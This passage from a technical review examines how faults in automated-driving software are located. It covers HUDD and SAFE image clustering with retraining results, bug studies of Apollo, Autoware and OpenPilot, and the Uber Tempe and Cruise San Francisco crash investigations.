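3. Start with each image in its own cluster and repeatedly merge similar clusters. Use the layer that gives the most compact clusters.
4. Have an engineer look at about five images from each cluster and name what they have in common.
5. Choose new images that resemble those in the clusters, label them and retrain the network.

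Most of the networks in the test analysed images of the driver rather than the road. IEE, a maker of in-car sensors, was developing four of them, which estimated gaze direction, drowsiness, head position and the location of facial features. The other two recognised traffic signs and eyeglasses. HUDD grouped the gaze network's 5,371 failing images into 16 clusters. Inspecting five images from each cluster would mean looking at only 1.5% of the failing images.

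The researchers could check the clusters for three of the networks because a simulator had generated the images from known settings. They listed values of these settings that were likely to cause errors, such as a gaze on the border between two directions. They counted a cluster as explanatory if its images had similar values for one setting and those values were close to a listed one. This was true of 87% of the clusters for gaze, 88% for head position and 57% for drowsiness. These results show how often the clusters match causes the researchers considered plausible, but they don't show that those causes produced the errors.

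*Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) describes SAFE, a successor to HUDD that, unlike HUDD, does not need access to the failing network's internal values. SAFE passes each failing image through a standard image network trained on everyday photographs, and groups images for which that network produces similar values, called features. These features describe what an image looks like rather than how the failing network processed it.

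Both studies used the clusters to help choose new images, then retrained the networks on them. The table compares the resulting accuracy, in per cent, with the accuracy from labelling and adding a similar number of random images.

| Network | Before | Random images | HUDD | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95 | 95.80 | 96.23 | 96.74 |
| Drowsiness | 88.03 | 92.33 | 94.41 | 96.29 |
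| Head position | 44.07 | 66.30 | 68.13 | 69.58 |
| Facial features | 44.99 | 73.83 | 75.23 | 79.17 |
| Traffic signs | 81.65 | 92.73 | 93.03 | 93.47 |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12 | 96.67 | 97.04 | 97.14 |

The largest gains, of 24 to 34 points, came on the two networks that had started below 50%, but adding random images alone produced most of that improvement. Using the clusters to choose training images added 0.3 to 2.1 points over random selection for HUDD and 0.5 to 5.3 for SAFE.

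### Comparing 99 ways of grouping

*Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2024) compared 99 combinations of features and clustering methods on six networks. Two of the networks processed images of the road, one to predict the steering angle and the other to locate nearby cars. The other four estimated gaze, drowsiness and head position, and detected unattended children.

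The researchers planted nine causes of error. They added noise or blur, darkened the image, shrank it within a black border, or added a hand, a mask, sunglasses, eyeglasses or an unfamiliar object. They altered only images that the network had previously handled correctly and mixed the results with ordinary failing images. They then measured two things:

- Purity is the share of a cluster's images that have the cluster's most common planted cause.
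- Coverage is the share of planted causes for which at least one cluster is 90% pure.

The researchers recommend extracting features with VGG-16, compressing them with UMAP, and forming clusters where many images lie close together. This combination had an average purity of 94.3% and coverage of 96.7%. For the two road networks, purity was 98.1% and 96.6%, and coverage was complete. Methods based on heatmaps or on a network trained to compress images had a median purity of about 65%, compared with 80% for methods using standard features without further training. The researchers suggest that heatmaps handle causes such as blur badly because blur affects every pixel, while a heatmap mainly shows which pixels drove the output.

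The only causes planted in the road networks' images were noise, blur, darkness and shrinking, which all change the whole image. A half-hidden pedestrian would be a harder test because the pedestrian fills only a small part of the street scene.

In a further test on ordinary errors by three of the driver-monitoring networks, the recommended method had a purity of 87%, and a version using HUDD's heatmaps had 92%. The recommended method found all the suspected causes, while the heatmap version found 91% of them. However, a cause only had to be the most common one in a cluster to count as found in this test.

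Rare causes were harder to find. The recommended method's coverage fell to 85% for planted causes that made up less than 18% of the failing images, and no method did well on causes that made up less than 5%. The recommended method also produced 174 clusters for the 28 causes it found, or about six per cause, so an engineer would often have to recognise that several clusters showed the same problem.

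### From a shared feature to a fault

Clusters are unlabelled, so someone must decide what the images in each one have in common. In the 2022 study, Attaoui and colleagues asked 19 doctoral students to do this by choosing from a list of possible answers, which is easier than thinking of a cause unaided. The students chose correctly in 89% of cases after seeing five images, 84% after ten and 74% after fifteen, although the differences could be due to chance. None of the images showed a road.

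Software can help name the clusters. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (2022) presents SEDE, which uses a simulator to derive expressions for what the images in a cluster share. In *CorrectAD*, experts describe why a planner failed in a sample of cases, the system clusters their descriptions, and a language model names each cluster. These categories depend on the experts having recognised the causes.

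A shared feature may also be incidental. Suppose 20 missed pedestrians form a cluster and all of them are standing beside parked vans. The vans are worth investigating if only 5% of detected pedestrians were beside vans, but are probably incidental if 95% were. HUDD and SAFE cannot make this comparison while forming clusters because they group only failing images, whereas suspiciousness scores for neurons also use passed tests. Even a figure of 5% would not prove that the vans contributed to the misses, since pedestrians beside vans may also be more likely to stand in shadow. To test each factor, developers could simulate the same scenes with and without the van, and then with and without the shadow.

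Knowing which feature causes the failures does not identify the fault. If darkness causes missed detections, the training set may lack night scenes, the confidence threshold may be too strict or the camera may be badly adjusted. One of HUDD's clusters contained images of eyes looking straight ahead. The gaze network could choose between eight directions, but straight ahead was not among them, so it got every one of these images wrong. New training images could not have corrected this until the engineers added a ninth class.

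## Bug records, crash investigations and recalls

Most tests of the methods described so far used planted faults or simulated failures. The repair histories of open-source driving software and official crash investigations cover real faults and failures, and also show how people locate faults without specialised tools.

### Repaired bugs in Apollo and Autoware

Garcia, Feng and colleagues examined 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware for *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (2020). They searched the tags and titles of merged pull requests up to July 2019 for words such as "fix", "error" and "flaw", which gave 766 candidates. Two researchers independently read the code and discussion for each candidate, then agreed on its cause, its symptoms and the component it affected. The total includes some duplicates, because several user reports can lead to one repair. Without the duplicates,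 Autoware has 211 bugs instead of 256.

Incorrect algorithms caused 139 of the bugs (28%), and incorrect configuration, mostly problems with building or installing the software, caused 136 (27%). Another 49 were mistakes in the documentation. The table shows the bugs in the five main driving modules. "Affected driving" covers symptoms such as the wrong speed, lane position or response to traffic lights.

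| Module | All bugs | Affected driving | Stopped the program or prevented it from building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 135 | 90 | 12 |
| Perception | 83 | 12 | 39 |
| Positioning | 57 | 13 | 23 |
| Prediction | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Control | 4 | 3 | 0 |

A method that always blamed the planning module would be right for 47% of these 287 bugs, and for 72% of the 125 that affected driving. Planning's large share helps to explain why planning bugs dominate the small sets of real bugs on which researchers have tested localisation methods. It also means that researchers can learn little about how well a method finds perception faults by testing it on bugs drawn from repositories.

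Few of the 83 recorded perception bugs resemble a failure to detect a pedestrian. Nearly half stopped the program or prevented it from building, and only 12 affected driving. None of the study's 20 symptom categories is specifically for failing to detect a road user. The closest, with four bugs, is wrong handling of an obstacle the car has already detected.

In the study by Garcia and colleagues, repairs to the 139 incorrect algorithms changed an average of 104 lines each. About a quarter of all the bugs had simpler causes, such as a wrong assignment or a missing condition, and their repairs typically changed 20 lines or fewer. Garcia and colleagues consider these simpler bugs suitable for existing tools that rank suspicious lines, but they expect bugs that need larger repairs to be much harder to locate.

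Chen, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems*, extended the search to November 2023. From 15,099 merged pull requests, they selected 1,331 repairs, 338 in Apollo and 993 in Autoware. They kept only requests that changed a single file, so that several repairs in one request would not confuse the analysis. This excludes faults that required changes to several files, so the sample may make faults look easier to locate than they are.

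About two thirds of the repairs corrected an algorithm. The paper gives the number as both 887 and 877. It lists 286 cases in planning and navigation algorithms, 39 in perception and sensing, and 15 in prediction.

Bug counts partly reflect what people are working on, so a module with few recorded bugs may just have few people repairing it. Changes to path planning made up 27.3% of the repair patterns in Autoware but 9.2% in Apollo. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to Autoware's larger planning module and its many outside contributors.

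Some faults lie between modules. Corrections to how modules work together made up 12.4% of the repair patterns in Apollo and 4.6% in Autoware, and corrections to how data passes through the program made up 13.6% across both systems. In one Autoware bug, code that should have discarded perception signals once they were too old discarded signals from an external source instead, so the car could have acted on outdated perception data. Developers fixed this by changing one variable name. A tool that identified perception as the faulty module would have sent them to roughly the right place, but the detector was not at fault.

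Recorded bugs are also hard to turn into usable test cases. A developer has to restore the old version of the software, build it and find a scene in which it fails. Wan and colleagues managed to recreate only a few of Apollo's fixed bugs for their test of DVCA.

### Why repositories rarely show faults in weights or data

Neither study has a category for a badly trained network. Garcia and colleagues list 13 causes, and one of them, "data", refers to data structures in the code, not training examples. Chen and colleagues list 27 patterns of repair at the level of the system's behaviour, none specifically for retraining a network or correcting labels. Researchers could have filed such repairs under "algorithm" or "other", where readers cannot count them separately.

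*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* describes a study of 235 OpenPilot bugs in which Tang and colleagues included a class for neural network bugs. They drew on the code repository and on Discord, a chat platform. Bugs in the interface with different car models made up 31.5% of the total, and planning and control bugs made up 26.0%. Neural network, hardware and user-interface bugs together made up the remaining 42.6%.

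The way developers repair networks also makes the faults hard to find in a repository. If they retrain a detector, the public record may show only that one large file of numbers has replaced another, with no changed line of code to show what was wrong. The title of the change may be "update model", which contains none of the words that Garcia and colleagues searched for. If the new network also needs new settings, the repair changes more than one file and falls outside Chen and colleagues' sample.

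Outside contributors can correct a line of code, but they usually cannot retrain a network if the company keeps the training data private. It is also less clear when to report a network's behaviour as a bug. A program that stops unexpectedly is plainly defective, but a detector that misses some pedestrians may be performing as well as its developers expected. The small number of weight and data faults in these records is therefore weak evidence that such faults are rare on the road.

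### Faults in OpenPilot's training data

Several of OpenPilot's past driving problems came from its training data. In 2017, the system tended to drift to the right, and for months its developers could not explain why. The network had learned from recorded drives, and a program had calculated the car's path in each drive partly from the readings of a gyroscope, a sensor that measures rotation. These readings shifted as the device warmed up, in a similar way in every device. The calculated paths were therefore wrong in the same direction, and the network learned to reproduce the error.

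Two years later, users reported that their cars were leaving lanes with clearly marked lines. The network was detecting an extra line in the middle of the lane. The developers collected more examples and noticed that all of them came from bright days. They then found the same false line in the training labels. The labelling software had mistaken sunlight reflected on the car's bonnet for a lane marking. They improved the labels for such scenes, retrained the network and released the new version.

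The developers had in effect done by hand what HUDD does with clusters, but the shared feature was only a clue. Finding the same mistake in the labels established the fault.

A third problem appeared in 2020, when cars cut across the inner line on long bends at night. The headlights created bright edges on continuous lane lines, and these edges moved with the car. A program that estimated the car's motion from such features misjudged the bends and again gave the network wrong paths to learn from. The developers made the program better at rejecting misleading features and retrained the network.

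In all three cases, the wrong labels came from a program or its sensors rather than from careless annotators. Correcting the labels by hand would have repaired the current dataset, but the same program would have mislabelled the next one. The errors were systematic, so a search for labels with unusually high loss might have missed them. Even after tracing the failure to particular training images, the developers would still have had to find out what had produced the labels.

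OpenPilot has also had faults in the software that prepares images for the network, rather than in the weights or the data. When a camera image was smaller than the network expected, software filled in the missing border. The training program and the program in the car did this differently, so the network received images on the road unlike those it was trained on. The developers made this kind of mistake four times. Each program could look correct on its own, so finding the fault required comparing the two.

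### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's recorded data to reconstruct how the software had interpreted her. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar first detected her.

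| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
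| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The forecasts kept changing because, whenever the perception software changed an object's label, the prediction software ignored the object's earlier positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary and usually assumed that vehicles in a lane would follow that lane. It could forecast that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only from movement observed while she was still labelled a pedestrian, and that label does not appear in the NTSB's timeline.

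At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around an object it had classified as stationary. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. Another rule then delayed braking for one second so that the system could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. After the delay, the software began to slow the car only gradually, because it was designed to brake hardest only when it could still avoid a collision. The operator had been looking down until about a second before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

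A developer could look for a fault in at least four places: the labels, the rule that ignored earlier positions, the assumptions about pedestrians away from crosswalks, and the limits on braking. Wan and colleagues point out that a wrong forecast alone does not show whether the error began in prediction or in the labels it received.

The software's braking limits roughly indicate when the forecast mattered most. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² without treating the situation as an emergency, if deceleration increased by no more than 5 m/s³. Reaching 7 m/s² would therefore take 1.4 seconds. From 20 metres per second, the car would travel about 26 metres in that time and another 16 before stopping, for a total of 42 metres.

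The recorded speeds put the car about 50 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the crash, when the software first labelled the woman a bicycle. A correct forecast at that moment would have left just enough room to stop if the software and brakes had responded within about 0.4 seconds. The forecast did not place her in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the crash, when the car was about 22 metres away. By then the car could not have stopped within those limits even without the delay in braking, though the delay could have made the impact worse.

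Uber later changed how the system combined sensor data and made forecasts so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed. Uber also let the system brake as hard as its limits permitted even when braking could only make a collision less severe, not prevent it. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified the woman correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

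Uber's test of its complete new system resembles a counterfactual rerun, but it cannot show which of the company's extensive changes mattered. To separate their effects, engineers could have added only the new rule about earlier positions to the old software and replayed the same sensor data. They could then have tested an improved detector with the old rule. If each change prevented the crash on its own, both would be workable repairs, and neither result would identify a single fault.

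Although the NTSB was independent of Uber, it depended on the company for its evidence. Uber supplied the recorded data and, at the investigators' request, a playback of what the sensors and vehicle had done. The driving system had reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, so a search for fault warnings would have found nothing. The investigation took more than 20 months and also covered Uber's staffing and supervision of its test cars, which no software search would reveal. Uber had stopped putting a second operator in the cars and rarely checked whether the remaining one was paying attention.

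### San Francisco, 2023: a wrong impact location and a wrong map

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car hit her, stopped briefly, and then drove about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause. Exponent completed its report ten weeks after the crash, and Cruise (2024) published a redacted version in a filing with a California regulator.

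Exponent investigated the first impact separately from the dragging. It calculated that, to avoid hitting the pedestrian, the car needed to send a braking command at least 0.78 seconds before contact. She landed in the car's lane at almost exactly that moment, so the collision may have been unavoidable. The car sent its first braking command only 0.25 seconds before contact, and an earlier one could have reduced its speed at impact.

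The car had been tracking both the pedestrian and the Nissan, and its forecasts for the two were consistent with a collision between them, which could have served as an earlier warning. But the planning software checked only whether either would enter the car's own path, not what might happen if they hit each other. Exponent counted this lack of anticipation as a contributing factor. Correcting it would mean adding a new ability, as with the side collisions for which *ROCAS* found no setting to change.

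The dragging followed from a longer chain of events:

1. Just before impact, the lidar sensors that the collision system relied on could see only the pedestrian's raised leg. The software's estimate of her position was wrong.
2. The collision system used that estimate and concluded that something had hit the side of the car, not the front.
3. For a side impact, the software chose to pull over in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.
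4. The car was already in the outermost lane. However, the map had a wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop.
5. The car drove on until a mismatch between its wheel speeds triggered an immediate stop. It came to rest 8.8 seconds after first hitting the pedestrian.

According to Exponent, the root cause of the dragging was the incorrect impact location, and the incorrect position estimate and the map label were contributing factors. The incorrect impact location is an error, whereas the map label is a fault that someone can correct. The design of the collision system may also be a fault, because the system relied on position data even when a sensor's view was largely blocked.

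Correcting either the impact location or the map would probably have prevented the dragging. The car was supposed to make an emergency stop after a front impact, and a correct map would have shown that it had already reached a suitable lane. A search that stops at the first successful correction, as DVCA does, would have left the other weakness in place, where it could contribute to a different crash.

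The pedestrian's label also became unstable in the Cruise crash, but Exponent ruled this out as a cause of the dragging. Cruise's collision software treated every object that was not a vehicle as it would a pedestrian, so the changing label did not affect its response. In the Tempe crash, similar instability had disrupted the forecasts. An unstable label in a recording may therefore not have caused the failure, and finding out requires examining how later code uses the label.

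A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. Exponent did not explain why in its conclusions. The network might have been trained on too few images of people in such positions, or later code might have discarded a correct detection. These two faults would require different repairs, and either would matter beyond this crash because a car must detect whether someone is underneath it before it moves.

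### What outsiders could check

Exponent had much better access than an ordinary outside researcher. Its engineers inspected the car, interviewed Cruise's staff and examined the recorded perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame. They also read Cruise's analysis of the cause. But Exponent said that it could not guarantee the accuracy or completeness of what Cruise supplied, and that it had too little time to evaluate every relevant part of the software.

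The public can check even less, because the released version of Exponent's report leaves out many details of how the software works and much of the analysis of what it did after the impact. Koopman (2024) published an analysis of the crash based on that version. An outside analyst can use it to test Exponent's reasoning and draw different lessons, but cannot test whether the recorded data support a different cause.

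Regulators also depended on what Cruise chose to explain. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks after the crash, alleging that Cruise had not told it about the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It concluded that staff had played or tried to play the full video at their first meetings with officials, but that internet problems had probably disrupted it at three of those meetings. Staff had not pointed out the dragging. A federal safety recall of Cruise's cars followed.

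A fault investigation can go wrong before anyone has examined the software. If investigators believe that a car hit someone and stopped, they will look for the cause of the collision but not ask why the car moved again, which was the part of the crash the software could most clearly have prevented.

### Handovers to a human driver

Test cars provide a much larger set of incidents, in which a human driver took over before anything worse happened. California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report how far the cars drive and how often these handovers, called disengagements, occur. According to VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*, the state counts a disengagement when the technology fails or when safety requires the driver to take immediate control. Critics say this definition lets companies withhold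 information.

Disengagement counts are an unreliable measure of how many faults a car has, because a cautious driver may take over when the software would have handled the situation, and a fault that causes no visible danger may never lead to a handover. A long distance between interventions, on which Wan and colleagues base their single-fault assumption, is therefore weak evidence that a car has few faults. For example, the car may not yet have encountered the kind of pedestrian that its detector persistently misses.

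Sorting disengagements by module is also harder when the company that built the car decides the cause. An engineer might record "perception" as the cause because an object was missing from the display, without checking whether a later filter had removed a correct detection. An outsider cannot correct the entry without the recording of the drive.

### Why crash investigations seldom reach the weights

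Neither the NTSB's account of the Tempe software nor Exponent's conclusions attribute the crash to particular weights or training examples. Investigators may have good reasons not to trace a crash that far. Keeping an object's earlier positions when its label changes makes a car safer whether the label changed because of bad training data, unsuitable weights or a dark street. This repair also protects against detector errors that nobody has seen yet.

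However, the detector may still be faulty. If it keeps labelling people who push bicycles as something else, another part of the software may later rely on the wrong label. To find out why it mislabels them, a crash investigator would need the version of the network that was in the car, its training data and enough computing power to retrain it, and may have none of these.

OpenPilot's developers could go further partly because they controlled the training data and the program that labelled it. They could also compare repeated complaints, which showed that the false lane lines appeared in bright sunshine. A crash investigation usually begins with a single event, so investigators would need to search the company's other recordings for similar errors that had caused no harm to find a pattern.

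Exponent's engineers inspected video and recorded data, reconstructed the movements of the cars and the pedestrian, and calculated stopping distances. Their published methods include none of the automated fault searches described in earlier sections. The NTSB likewise built its timeline from a playback, and most of the tools designed for driving software did not exist when it investigated the Tempe crash. Some of this work follows the same logic as the tools. For example, Exponent's calculation of the last moment for braking has much the same purpose as DVCA's search for the decisive message.

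Real investigations could provide much better tests for those tools if companies released the recording together with the repair. The study of Volvo's driverless trucks did this within one company, but only for code changes. The OpenPilot cases would make another useful test, in which a tool would receive the night-time complaints and the training data and have to identify the program that misread headlight reflections as fixed points on the road.
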